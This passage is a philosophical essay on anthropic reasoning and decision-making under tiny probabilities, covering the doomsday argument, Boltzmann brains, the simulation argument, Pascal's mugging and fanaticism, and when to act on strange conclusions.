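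The doomsday argument offers very little support for the fear that AI will cause a catastrophe within a few years. If the population levelled off at 12 billion and people lived to 80, there would be about 150 million births a year, and the total number of humans ever born would take nearly 700 years to rise from about 100 billion to 200 billion. If humanity went extinct in ten years, the total would be roughly 101 billion, and a present-day birth rank is only about twice as likely with that total as with 200 billion. The argument therefore barely favours a disaster in the next decade over one in the 27th century. It counts mainly against futures in which humanity spreads through the galaxy and the total becomes vastly larger.

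### Two rules for counting oneself

The self-sampling assumption is the rule that every observer should reason as if they were a random sample from the set of all observers. Bostrom defends it in *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* by imagining a hundred cubicles, 90 blue on the outside and 10 red, with one person in each. If everyone guesses that their own cubicle is blue, 90% are right, compared with about half if everyone guesses by flipping a coin.

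He then changes the case so that God tosses a fair coin and creates a hundred people in numbered cubicles if it lands heads, but only ten people, in cubicles 1 to 10, if it lands tails. A woman finds herself in cubicle 7. She was ten times as likely to be there if God created ten people than if he created a hundred, so her credence in tails should rise from 50% to 91%. The doomsday argument has the same structure with larger numbers.

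However, all hundred people exist in the case with the colours, while in the case with the coin 90 of them exist only if it landed heads. For such cases, the self-indication assumption adds the rule that a person should reason as if she were a random pick from all the observers who *might* exist. Her existence then favours worlds with more observers, in proportion to their number. Before the woman learns her cubicle number, she should think heads ten times as likely as tails. Learning that the number is 7 shifts the odds towards tails by a factor of ten, so she ends at 50%.

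Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, shows that taking one's own existence into account exactly cancels the doomsday shift. Doing so multiplies the probability of each future by the total number of people in it, while taking birth rank into account divides the probability by the same number.

| Odds of the small total against the large one | Self-sampling alone | Self-indication added |
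|---|---|---|
| From ordinary evidence | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| After she considers that she exists | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 |
| After she considers her birth rank | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

To decide whether to add the second rule, Olum describes two experiments he thinks everyone will agree about. In both, an experimenter has a large pool of people in separate waiting rooms and flips a coin to decide whether to move ten of them or a thousand into numbered rooms. If she picks them at random, anyone picked should be 99% confident of being one of a thousand, then drop back to 50% on seeing a room number of ten or lower. If she has instead promised one person a place however the coin lands, being picked gives that person no information, and seeing a room number of ten or lower should make that person 99% confident that only ten were moved.

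Olum argues that coming into existence is like the random pick, because the experimenter could not have made that promise to all thousand people. To accept the doomsday argument, a person has to think that God was bound to create her in particular. The argument is good, but the analogy is imperfect because some people in the pool wait and are never picked, whereas nobody waits to exist.

Self-sampling alone also seems to give people absurd powers. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would do great damage without killing everyone, and humanity firmly resolves to colonise space if it does. If colonisation would multiply the number of people who ever live a thousandfold, everyone alive today would be exceptionally early among all humans, so doomsday reasoning lowers the probability of the explosion from 90% to under 1%. The probability falls just as far if whether the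 star explodes is already settled but the light has yet to reach us.

Self-indication also has a problem, which Bostrom illustrates with the case of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories of the universe that are equally simple and fit the data equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. When they plan an experiment to decide between the theories, a philosopher who accepts self-indication tells them not to bother, because the larger universe is already a trillion times as likely. Even if the experiment favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, she would still favour the larger one by a million to one. Carroll (2017) remarks in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* that it seems presumptuous to rule out a plausible theory of the cosmos just by thinking.

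But self-sampling can be presumptuous too. Carroll retells a case by the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki in which biochemists give a 50% chance to life in Jupiter's atmosphere and are sure that, if it exists, it includes a trillion intelligent beings. By self-sampling, the fact that we are human makes it less than 1% likely that these beings exist, even though nobody has looked for them. Using the rule also requires deciding who counts as an observer. In Olum's variant of the coin toss, God creates either ten humans, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. Whether a human in a low-numbered room should conclude anything about the coin depends on whether chimpanzees count as observers.

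So a person with a prior of 5% for the small total should end at 98% under one rule and stay at 5% under the other. The difference comes entirely from the choice of rule, which philosophers have disputed for decades, and not from evidence about asteroids or AI. Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument ultimately fails, but also that nobody had refuted it when he wrote. Someone who is unsure can't quite ignore it. If she gives it a 10% chance of being sound, a crude weighted average of the two answers puts the probability of the small total at about 14%. She should remember that the extra nine points depend on the rule, and drop them if she stops believing it.

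### Brains that form by chance

Carroll prefers a rule by the statistician Radford Neal, under which a person treats herself as a random pick from only those observers who share everything she seems to see and remember. Jovians and people of the distant future do not share her experiences, so their numbers no longer matter. Boltzmann brains are harder to exclude, because some of them would share her experiences exactly.

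A Boltzmann brain is a conscious brain that forms when particles in a disordered region fall by chance into the right arrangement. It is named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who considered whether the orderly world around us might be a chance fluctuation. Such a brain would have whatever memories the arrangement encoded, perhaps of a childhood and a physics degree, but none of them would be connected to real events.

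This is a worry because physics seems to predict such brains in enormous numbers. The universe's expansion is accelerating, and the simplest explanation is that empty space contains a constant amount of energy. If that never changes, matter will thin out to almost nothing, but space will keep a temperature of about 2×10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. That may be enough for rare fluctuations to produce brains. Maggiani, in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, cites an estimate by Carroll of one brain every 10^(10^66) years, a number with 10^66 zeros. Over endless time, even that rate would produce an unlimited number of brains, including countless duplicates of every brain that has ever lived. Ordinary brains would exist only in a brief era near the beginning.

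Carroll argues that evolution, which may seem a much likelier source of brains than chance, works only because the early universe was extraordinarily orderly. Once that order is gone, chance will produce a single brain far more often than a whole planet where brains could evolve.

Standard cosmology may not predict all this. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that space would eventually settle into a quantum state in which nothing ever happens, so no brains would form. Other physicists think things can happen even in such a state. The answer depends on how to interpret quantum mechanics, and Carroll calls the issue murky.

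Looking around does not settle the matter either. Carroll imagines a scientist who points out that she has arms and legs, and that her radio telescope picks up radiation left over from the Big Bang. She says that if all this were a fluctuation, it should vanish in a moment, so she waits, looks again, and finds the radiation still there. Her colleague replies that in a randomly fluctuating universe, almost all observers who believe they have just waited and looked again are fluctuations too.

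### Carroll's charge of cognitive instability

Carroll concludes that nobody can have empirical evidence against being a fluctuation, and he looks for another reason to reject the idea. Someone who believes she is a Boltzmann brain does so because of cosmology. But if she is one, her beliefs about cosmology arose by chance, and she has no reason to trust them. Carroll calls such theories "cognitively unstable", a term he borrows from the philosopher David Albert. *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (Page, 2017) quotes him as saying that "they cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed".

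His remedy is to give every theory in which Boltzmann brains dominate a prior of zero, or very nearly zero. He rejects these theories entirely, not just the idea that we are Boltzmann brains, because he sees no honest way to accept a universe full of such brains and assume we are not among them.

However, a belief can be true even if there is no hope of justifying it. Maggiani cites an example from the philosopher Matthew Kotzen in which a group controls all of a person's evidence, including her evidence about the group. She could never build an evidence-based case that this is happening, but if the theory were reasonable on other grounds and explained what she sees, it might still deserve more than negligible credence. Page agrees with Carroll that Boltzmann brain theories are unstable, but says that ordinary Bayesian reasoning already rules them out, so no special rule is needed.

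### The Labelscramble pill

Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, goes further and argues that the instability is an illusion. As he describes it, a person seems unable to settle on either belief about whether she is a Boltzmann brain. If she believes that she is one, she is like someone who trusts a clock after learning that it displays random times. If she believes that she isn't, she can trust her cosmology. But that cosmology implies that Boltzmann brains with her experiences vastly outnumber ordinary people, so she should think that she is one after all.

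He tests both sides on a simpler case. A woman swallows a pill from a bottle that she is fairly sure contains aspirin. Then she reads the label, which describes "Labelscramble", a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions in place of the real text on pill bottles. If she hasn't taken Labelscramble, she is reading the label correctly, which means she has taken it. If she has taken it, she can't trust the label, which was her only reason for thinking so.

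What she should believe depends on what else she thought possible beforehand, and Elga fills in the story in three ways.

Suppose she was certain that Labelscramble was the only hallucinogen around, that the label was accurate, and that her eyesight was perfect unless she took a hallucinogen. She then had no way to see those words without having taken the drug. With L for her having taken it and E for what she sees:

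P(L | E) = 1, because P(E and not L) = 0

She should be certain that she took Labelscramble, because only the drug could have produced this experience. Her belief is stable because this reason doesn't depend on her being able to read labels. The output of a faculty can be evidence both that the faculty is broken and that it happens to be right this time.

Few people are so certain of so much. In Elga's next version she gives a little credence to many suspicious hypotheses: that the bottle contains Labelscramble, that it contains some other hallucinogen, that somebody labelled it at random, that her eyes are failing, and so on. Elga uses only symbols here, but numbers help. Say there are 20 such hypotheses at 0.1% each, which leaves 98% for the ordinary story, and say that what she sees is 10,000 times as likely under any of them as under the ordinary story. Each suspicious hypothesis then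 gets a weight of 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000, or 20,000 for all of them, against 98 for the ordinary story:

- P(something is wrong | E) = 20,000 / 20,098, or about 99.5%
- P(Labelscramble | E) = 1,000 / 20,098, or about 5%

She should be almost certain that something is wrong but still doubt that she took Labelscramble. Doubting that she took it doesn't require her to trust the label, as it seemed to, because there are 19 other reasons not to trust it.

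Elga's final version adds that anyone who labels bottles at random uses the labels of real drugs, while Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters, which are almost always gibberish. If there are 10,000 real drugs, a random labeller has a one in 10,000 chance of using the label "Labelscramble". If each character is one of 26 letters or a space, Labelscramble has about a one in 10^143 chance of producing any particular text of that length. So a readable label that says "Labelscramble" is nearly conclusive evidence that she did not take Labelscramble, although something else is very probably wrong.

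### Elga's model of Boltzmann brains

Elga then applies the lesson to cosmology with a simple model. He assumes a rational person who gets her credences by updating a prior on her total evidence, which includes the physics that seems to show that the universe is large. She updates in the spirit of self-sampling, though Elga acknowledges that the right rule is disputed. He also grants that, in a large universe, Boltzmann brains with her evidence vastly outnumber ordinary people with it.

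Her conclusion depends on whether she accepts the indifference principle. If she rejects it, she can believe in a large universe full of Boltzmann brains and remain confident that she is human, so there is no trap. If she accepts it, she must almost entirely rule out being an ordinary human in a large universe. The main remaining hypotheses are that the universe is small and she is human, or that it is large and she is a Boltzmann brain.

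A human in a small universe would be unlikely to find strong evidence for a large one. But Boltzmann brains could have a far wider range of experiences than humans, so any particular humanlike experience would be much rarer among them. Suppose a human in a small universe has a one in a billion chance of seeing her evidence, and a Boltzmann brain has a one in a trillion trillion chance. With equal priors, the odds are 10^15 to 1 that she is a human in a small universe. As with the random characters, her evidence is far too coherent to have come from the source it describes.

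Elga then considers a case more favourable to the trap, in which the evidence for a large universe is so overwhelming that even a Boltzmann brain would be likelier to have it than a human in a small universe. Someone with this evidence should now consider other hypotheses that she had sensibly ignored, such as that everyone she has met is an actor in an elaborate conspiracy, that she is insane, or that she is a brain in a vat. As with the 20 suspicious hypotheses, she should think that one of them is true without being confident of any. She might become confident that she is a Boltzmann brain only if her evidence were vastly likelier under that hypothesis than under every rival, which Elga finds implausible. Even then, her confidence would be stable, like the woman's certainty when the drug was the only possible culprit.

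Elga argues convincingly that there is no trap. In every version, a person who has fixed her priors and decided how likely her evidence is on each hypothesis can reach a stable answer. The particular answer is much less secure. A physicist who followed the model would take strong astronomical evidence for a large universe as a reason to believe in a small one, which sounds much like the presumptuous philosopher. The answer also depends on self-sampling. Under self-indication, as Maggiani points out, a medieval peasant who looked at an oddly shaped cloud would have had overwhelming evidence for a universe full of Boltzmann brains, because such a universe contains so many observers having that experience. Maggiani sets self-indication aside for this reason, but the example may equally be a reason to doubt that anyone has found the right rule.

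A further technical difficulty is that the usual rule for updating assumes people know what their evidence was, but someone who may be a Boltzmann brain can't assume she remembers it correctly. According to Maggiani, an earlier draft of Elga's paper dealt with this by what he called bracketing, which means she should update on the fact that she *seems* to remember certain results, not on the results themselves.

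### A mundane explanation and a subtler worry

Maggiani accepts Elga's point that something must be wrong and suggests a mundane explanation. Physicists treat many of their best theories as effective theories, which are reliable only within a certain range. For example, equations that treat a solid as continuous work very well at larger scales but fail at the scale of atoms, about a tenth of a nanometre. Maggiani proposes that standard cosmology also has a limited range and shouldn't be extended to 10^(10^66) years, because some deeper theory would apply instead long before then. The energy of empty space might change, for instance, and make the universe collapse or tear everything apart. Either would leave no time for Boltzmann brains to form.

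This is much more plausible than a conspiracy or a vat, so it deserves a higher prior and ends up with most of the credence. It also lets cosmologists keep their theory. But Maggiani admits that it does not rule out every theory that includes Boltzmann brains. Unless self-sampling is broadly right, a person still needs a low prior for such theories as a group, and he does not claim to justify one. It also would not help someone who found direct evidence. In a story he retells from the philosopher Hartry Field, a maintenance man dusting brains in vats ought to worry when he notices that their program is labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats".

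Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, thinks that most of this debate has been about the wrong danger. He grants that nobody should conclude that she is a Boltzmann brain. But suppose it came to seem that cosmologists had established their abundance as firmly as they have established that there are many galaxies. A person who accepts the indifference principle has three options:

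- The brains really are superabundant, in which case she is almost certainly one and can trust nothing.
- The scientists exist and agree, but the science is wrong.
- The science only *appears* to say this, because she is dreaming, or someone is deceiving her, or her memory is faulty.

To keep her normal trust in her picture of the world, she has to accept that the science is mistaken. That becomes harder as the evidence for it seems stronger.

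Pittard compares the case to someone who collects 100 coins from fountains, shops and sofas, flips each once in an empty wood, and sees them all land tails. The chance of that is about one in 10^30. However firmly the person dismissed the idea of an ultrarealistic dream that morning, they should perhaps now take it more seriously than luck. In a 2023 article on Boltzmann brain cosmology, the philosopher David Wallace had argued that anyone who gives sceptical scenarios low priors should still think their apparent scientific evidence is very unlikely to be an illusion. Pittard objects that low priors do not guarantee this. A dream in which 100 coins land tails can have a tiny prior and still become the leading explanation once the coins have landed tails, if every alternative explains the result worse.

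He seems right about the logic, but the worry is remote in practice. He concedes that the evidence for Boltzmann brains is currently too weak to create much pressure. Cosmology is unsettled, so it wouldn't be very surprising if its leading models were wrong about the very distant future.

Some philosophers would rather give up the indifference principle. Sinan Dogramaci and Miriam Schoenfield argue that it has the absurd consequence that even someone who took it for granted that she was an ordinary observer could never become confident that most brains with her evidence were Boltzmann brains. Pittard replies that their reasoning would also undermine ordinary statistics. He imagines a researcher who samples one sim at random from a virtual world where some sims are perfectly reliable and others have random beliefs. The same reasoning implies that, even if she knew her sim was reliable, she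 could never learn from it that most sims with its beliefs were of the random kind. This case doesn't involve any question about which observer she is, so the fault must lie somewhere other than in the indifference principle.

*Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) presents a more radical way out. In it, a believer in an external physical world and an opponent set out their disagreement together. The opponent holds that a person is fundamentally a pattern of information with no location. What the person experiences next depends on which continuation a perfect method of induction would predict from that pattern, so the number of copies of their brain drifting through space does not matter. This avoids the counting problem but requires denying that the physical world is fundamental. The two leave readers to judge whether that is a solution.

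### Evidence for simulations from inside one

Elga built his model for Boltzmann brains, but the objection it answers closely resembles Birch's charge of selective scepticism. If a person thinks she is a sim because of what she knows about computers, and she is right, then she learned it all inside the simulation. This can seem to show that her belief undermines itself and can be ignored.

The pill case shows why that is too hasty. Her evidence is that computers *seem* to her capable of enormous power, and she can ask how likely that would be on each hypothesis without first deciding whether she is a sim. Bostrom and Chalmers made a similar point when they argued that the charge fails whether or not we are in a simulation. Elga's approach has the advantage of showing what information is missing.

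Suppose she starts with 90% credence that her world has few or no sims, 5% that she is a sim whose makers copied their own physics, and 5% that she is a sim whose makers invented a different physics. (By the indifference principle, she can neglect being a non-sim in a world full of sims.) Makers who copied their own physics must have had powerful computers, so say there is a 90% chance that computing would look powerful to their sims, and a 30% chance that it would look powerful to her under each of the other two hypotheses. When she learns that computing does look powerful, the weights become 27, 4.5 and 1.5, and her credence in being a sim rises from 10% to about 18%. If she had put the whole 10% on invented physics, her credence in being a sim would have stayed at 10%.

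These figures are only illustrative, but they show that evidence about computing can support the simulation hypothesis without any instability. Birch's objection still limits that support, by an amount that depends on her prior for simulations with copied physics.

The possibility that we are sims is also harder to dismiss than the possibility that we are Boltzmann brains. Boltzmann brains would mostly have chaotic experiences, so a coherent life is strong evidence against being one. But a sim in an accurate ancestor simulation would have experiences as orderly as ours. Elga's reasoning therefore removes one objection to the simulation argument without providing another quick refutation.

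Carroll's remedy is to give a near-zero prior to any world where misled observers predominate. This rule presumably covers deceived sims as well as Boltzmann brains, and Maggiani reports a very odd consequence that Elga draws from it in the earlier draft. Humanity could build a system of sensors that would create vast numbers of misled sims if a nuclear war ever began, and none otherwise. By Carroll's rule, we could then be almost certain that there would be no nuclear war, or that something would mysteriously stop us from building the system. Neither conclusion is believable, so the simulation hypothesis needs a prior based on its merits.

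The choice of anthropic rule also matters here. Someone who adopts self-indication to escape the doomsday argument has to apply it to sims too. Suppose she gives a 0.1% chance to a world with a million sims who share her evidence, and 99.9% to a world where she is the only such observer. Self-indication multiplies the weight of the first world by about a million, so she ends up about 99.9% confident that she is a sim. She can't avoid this conclusion by choosing the rule case by case according to which answer is more comforting.

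The version of the pill case with 20 hypotheses is the most useful guide to strange personal experiences. Suppose someone experiences a coincidence so striking that it feels like a glitch in the program. A simulation could explain it, but so could the dreams, hallucinations and conspiracies that Pittard lists alongside deceptive simulations, or something more ordinary, such as a misremembered detail or a friend's practical joke. She may be justified in being nearly certain that her first account of the event was wrong. But she should still think a simulation unlikely, unless she already considered it much more probable than the other explanations or simulators would be especially likely to produce that very event.

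## When a strange conclusion should change what one does

Suppose someone has thought all this through and settled on a 20% credence that she is a sim. To decide how much to save for retirement, she also needs a view of what is at stake if she is a sim and if she isn't, and a rule for weighing stakes against probabilities. If she uses a bad rule, she can make a serious mistake even when her credence is reasonable.

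A comment on *when to get off the train to crazy town*, an online essay about following moral arguments to odd places, shows that someone can accept a conclusion without acting on it. The commenter, Saulius, once concluded that the best possible future was a "hedonium shockwave", in which an AI fills the universe with tiny machines just sentient enough to feel bliss. He thought he should devote his life to making this more likely, but he put off doing anything about it. When he asked himself why, he realised that the prospect made him sad. He had thought he was an almost pure utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total happiness they produce, but he decided that the theory only roughly described what he cared about.

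The delay helped because he used it to look for a mistake. Alexander has heard of a man who acted more quickly and became a religious fundamentalist because of Pascal's Wager, the 17th-century argument that even a small chance of infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God.

### Pascal's mugging and three ways to refuse

Pascal's mugging is a case in which a tiny probability of an enormous outcome dominates a decision. A stranger asks a woman for $10 and promises to use magical powers to save a quadrillion lives in return. She thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth. Expected value theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. By that rule, paying him saves 1,000 lives on average, far more than $10 could do anywhere else. If she lowers her probability, he can promise to save more lives.

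*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a donor with $2,000, which will certainly save one life if she spends it on bednets against malaria. She could instead fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful simulated lives in the far future. Expected value theory ranks the research higher even if that chance is one in 10^100, and would still do so if the bednets saved a billion lives.

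Fanaticism is the claim that such verdicts are right in general. For any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that

a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also includes the claim that, for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse.

People do reason this way about real causes. Bostrom has suggested that, since humanity could thrive on Earth for another billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percent might be worth a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. Anyone who dismisses the stranger but accepts this argument has to explain the difference. Part of the explanation may be that the danger itself isn't tiny. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, trying to prevent it is no more Pascalian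 than wearing a seat belt, although one person may still be able to reduce that chance only very slightly.

There are three main ways to refuse the mugger, and each has a cost.

Many economists limit how much any outcome can count. For example, a world with N good lives might score N / (N + 100 billion), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. No outcome can then add more than 1, so a one in 10^100 chance of even an unlimited number of good lives is worth almost nothing. But the value of saving a life now depends on how many other good lives there have been. If there have been 100 billion, this scale favours a gamble on unlimited good lives over saving one life only if the gamble's chance of success is above one in 200 billion. Someone offered a chance of one in 200.5 billion should therefore save the life. If archaeologists then discover that ancient Egypt had a billion more good lives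 than anyone thought, the cut-off moves to one in 201 billion and she should gamble instead, though nothing she does can affect the Egyptians. The philosopher Derek Parfit first raised this kind of objection.

Several philosophers, and some of the early probability theorists, would ignore tiny probabilities by treating any chance below some threshold as zero. Under this rule, a minute change in probability across the threshold can matter more than a billion lives. The result also depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. If the threshold is one in a million, she can divide a 1% risk of disaster into 100,000 ways it might happen, each with a chance of one in ten million, and ignore them all. She needs a further rule about which possibilities to group together.

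One response is to lower the prior as the stakes rise. Very few people can ever decide the fate of 10^24 others, so perhaps a stranger's claim to offer someone that power should start with a prior of about one in 10^24. If the prior always falls in proportion to the number of lives promised, the expected gain stays at about one life. But suppose the stranger then does something a billion times more likely if he is honest than if he is lying, such as opening a glowing door in the sky. The listener's credence rises to about one in 10^15. She is still almost certain that he is lying, yet the expected gain is now a billion lives. To prevent this, the prior would have to fall much faster than the stakes rise, and she would then be unable to recognise a real emergency on that scale, even if every telescope on Earth showed an asteroid coming.

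### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson concludes from problems like these that fanaticism is the most plausible option left. He admits it is very counterintuitive, but he doesn't think intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

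He also has arguments that don't assume expected value theory. One starts with saving a single life for certain. Taking a 99% chance of saving a thousand lives instead seems better. Cutting that probability by 1% of itself and multiplying the lives by another thousand seems better again. After about 22,900 such steps, the chance is one in 10^100. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to refuse at least one of these trades or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

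Those who reject fanaticism may also have to judge a bet differently when only the size of its stakes changes. With the capped scale above, a person could prefer an even chance of saving ten lives to saving one for certain, yet refuse the same bet with both numbers multiplied by a quadrillion. In Wilkinson's last argument, a woman doesn't know how many good lives there were in the distant past, including in ancient India, but she knows that whatever a historian told her, she would then prefer the gamble. Under many rules that avoid fanaticism, she should prefer the safe option until she asks. It is hard to justify a preference that she knows she would reverse after hearing any answer.

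These are good arguments about which of two gambles is better when the probabilities are known, but they don't show that anyone should pay the stranger. A second stranger might offer even more lives to those who refuse the first, and there is some tiny chance that the $10 would do astronomical good if spent on physics books. A fanatic has to compare these tiny probabilities without any evidence. Unless they cancel exactly, how she lives will depend on which one she guesses is slightly larger. So a person can accept that Wilkinson may be right about the ranking and still refuse to pay.

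### When large numbers swamp the evidence

Carlsmith worries that the priors version of the simulation argument is an "epistemic" kind of Pascal's mugging. Even if a person thinks each of 1,000 worlds where humans are simulated is ten times less likely than the one world where humans are the simulators, the 1,000 worlds together are 100 times more likely.

In an ordinary Pascal's mugging, the large number matters only when she multiplies stakes by probability, so her beliefs can stay sensible even if her decisions don't. Here the number directly affects her beliefs, so a ceiling on value doesn't protect her. Ignoring each of the 1,000 worlds as too improbable would repeat the slicing mistake.

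Nothing keeps the number at 1,000. Carlsmith imagines someone who is a terrible cook, takes no interest in food, and wonders whether she is a character in a futuristic cooking show. Say her life is a million times less likely to turn up in such a show than on an original planet. If the original civilisation will run a trillion shows, she is still a million times likelier to be in one of them than on the original planet. (It wouldn't be her best guess, since other simulations would fit her life better.)

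His most extreme case is a world where all the evidence is against simulations. Computing is far too expensive, brains depend on physics that no computer can copy, every government bans simulations, and an asteroid is about to kill everyone. He compares this with a world in which a vast civilisation simulates that situation an enormous number of times. If the vast civilisation is a trillion times less likely on priors but runs 10^24 of these simulations, the odds are a trillion to one that the asteroid and the bans are themselves simulated.

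That result ought to worry anyone who likes the simulation argument. Bostrom's version was supposed to rest on what people have learned about computers, but if the numbers are large enough, learning the opposite makes no difference. The same reasoning would work for a universe full of deceptive demons.

A person can avoid the extreme case by comparing only worlds with equal numbers of observers, or by giving larger worlds lower priors. Carlsmith allows both moves, and neither refutes the more modest simulation argument. But he notes that the reasoning behind that argument extends quite naturally to the extreme case, much as self-indication leads to the presumptuous philosopher. He advises being wary of any argument that is new, clever and driven by huge numbers, including the simulation argument.

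### Refusing an argument one cannot refute

Alexander has a more general defence, which he calls epistemic learned helplessness. When a field is full of convincing false theories, he sticks to his prior. A friend had complained to him that most people lack the basic skill of believing arguments. Alexander agreed at first, then decided that this skill would be a disaster for most people, because swindlers and politicians can out-argue them on almost anything. He thinks they are sensible to refuse to be talked into beliefs that sound weird, and that taking ideas seriously should be the last skill a person learns, after the skills that help tell good ideas from bad ones.

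Failing to find a flaw in an argument tells someone much only if she would probably have spotted one. Suppose she starts with even odds that the argument is flawed. If she is new to the field and would spot a flaw only 30% of the time, finding none lowers the chance that the argument is flawed from 50% to about 41%. An expert who would spot a flaw 95% of the time, starting from the same odds, can lower it to about 5%.

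Doctors are Alexander's example of the policy working well. He once heard someone complain that doctors ignore the latest exciting studies and then, almost immediately, that between 50% and 90% of medical studies are wrong. Waiting for repeated trials delays the treatments that work by some months but spares patients the ones that don't. He puts terrorists at the other extreme. One study found that they were disproportionately well educated, often as engineers. He suspects that a clever engineer who has never lost an argument has no defence against a good argument for violence. This is speculation, but it is a fair warning that skill in argument can make a person easier to mislead.

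In a January 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra describes how Open Philanthropy, the foundation where she worked, divided its money among views of how to do good. One of them is longtermism. Its strong form holds that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than anything done for people today, because so many people could live if humanity settled space. Cotra compares following such reasoning to riding "a train going to crazy town". Some of her colleagues stopped before reaching that conclusion, while the longtermists kept following the argument.

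Cotra was more willing to bet everything on longtermism until she looked at the arguments that lie beyond it, including the doomsday and simulation arguments. She reached no firm view about either, but they led somewhere stranger than she was comfortable with, which gave her more sympathy for people who felt that way about longtermism. She jokes in the interview that she has an infinitely strong reason to believe in a universe tiled with copies of that very conversation, because that is where she would be most likely to have her present experience.

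Cotra's solution is to put some of the money behind a strange view and keep the rest out of it. Dividing the money in proportion to credence would do this, but if it were divided by how much good each view claims is at stake, even a 1% credence in longtermism could take the whole budget. She also likes what she calls fairness agreements, in which she pictures each view as a person who gets a third of the money before learning anything about the world. The longtermist would promise to give most of her share away if extinction turned out to be very unlikely, in return for more if it turned out to be a serious danger. Cotra would let these agreements govern perhaps only a quarter of the budget, because nobody knows how much the imaginary people should know beforehand.

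Discomfort alone is a poor guide to when to stop following an argument, since plenty of true ideas have made people uncomfortable. Cotra gives better, practical reasons for stopping. Someone who bets everything on the far future can't learn from results as she goes, may never see any in her lifetime, and will struggle to tell what she caused. An argument for acting without any feedback needs to be much stronger than one whose mistakes will soon show.

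The obvious objection is that this kind of caution would have led people to dismiss AI risk. *when to get off the train to crazy town* points out that AI safety and biosecurity were much less mainstream five years earlier, and claims that nobody has found crazy town yet. Cotra describes longtermist causes that had only about ten people working on them. Anyone who refused on principle to consider odd arguments would have missed all of these.

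This objection is fair against refusing to *think* about such arguments, but weaker against refusing only to act on them. A list of strange ideas that became respectable leaves out the ones that went nowhere, and Saulius's account of the hedonium shockwave, posted under the same essay, sounds rather crazy. Popularity doesn't make AI risk real either. More importantly, AI systems can be built and tested, so evidence can strengthen or weaken the case for worrying about them. Someone who kept to her prior in the early days could have changed her mind as results came in, but she would have been late, and nobody would have been ready if everyone had done the same.

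That is a reason for a few people to go further than most, preferably in ways they can reverse. As the essay rightly points out, getting off the train isn't final, because trains run in both directions every few minutes, and a weekend of conversations takes little time. A 22-year-old who has just started a master's degree in nanotechnology can still move into AI safety, and can move out again if she changes her mind. But someone who gives away her savings because she believes the world is about to end can't get them back if she is wrong.

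### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ignoring an argument completely is still rather crude. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable*, set out a more exact way to allow for the possibility that it is wrong. With X for the conclusion and A for the argument being sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

They were concerned with reassuring estimates of very small risks. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake. Suppose also that, if it does, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

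The same formula tames alarming arguments. Take a reader who thinks there is a 20% chance that some version of the simulation argument is sound, premises included, and that it would then make her 99% likely to be a sim. If it is flawed, she goes back to her earlier credence of 1%:

P(sim) = 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.206

Her credence should be about 21%. If she then reads a version with a stated probability of 99.99% and gives it the same 20% chance of being sound, her credence should still be about 21%. Once the stated probability is close to 100%, her credence depends almost entirely on how likely the argument is to be sound, and raising the stated probability further barely changes it.

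There is no exact way to estimate the chance of a flaw, but past corrections give some indication. Bostrom and a colleague published a patch for his argument eight years after it appeared, and a later critic claimed that the patch also needed fixing. This suggests that one in 1,000 would be far too low a figure for the chance of a serious mistake in a long philosophical argument about the nature of reality, though it doesn't show that Bostrom's whole argument fails.

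The formula is less helpful against Pascal's mugging, and can even make the problem worse. If a woman calculates that the stranger has one chance in 10^100 of being honest, she has to admit that her calculation might be wrong, which raises her credence that the stranger is honest.

### What follows from probably being a sim

Suppose a long-term project would be worth 1,000 if the world is unsimulated and nothing if it is simulated, perhaps because the simulation will end before the project pays off. Instead, a person could help somebody today, which is worth 1 either way. If p is her credence in being a sim, the project is better as long as

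1,000 × (1 − p) > 1

The two options are worth the same at p = 99.9%. At a credence of one third, which is near the top of the range a careful reader may hold, the project is still worth about 667 times as much. By the previous formula, she couldn't reach 99.9% through an argument she thought had even a 1% chance of being flawed, unless she had other grounds for being nearly certain. Any value the project has inside a simulation strengthens the case for it, and if it is worth 10 there, it is the better option at every credence.

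The break-even point depends on the ratio of the stakes. If the project were worth only ten times as much as helping today, a credence of 90% would be enough to change her mind.

Brian Tomasik, in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, argues that this way of counting leaves out other people who choose as she does. If there are many short-lived simulations of people like her, they will tend to make the same choice, so her decision to help somebody today is repeated across them. Say there is a 70% chance that there are no simulations and a 30% chance that there are a million for every original. Counting only her own place in the world, the long-term project is worth about 700 and helping today is worth 1. Counting everyone who chooses as she does, the project is worth 1,000, because there is one original in either case, and helping today is worth about 300,000.

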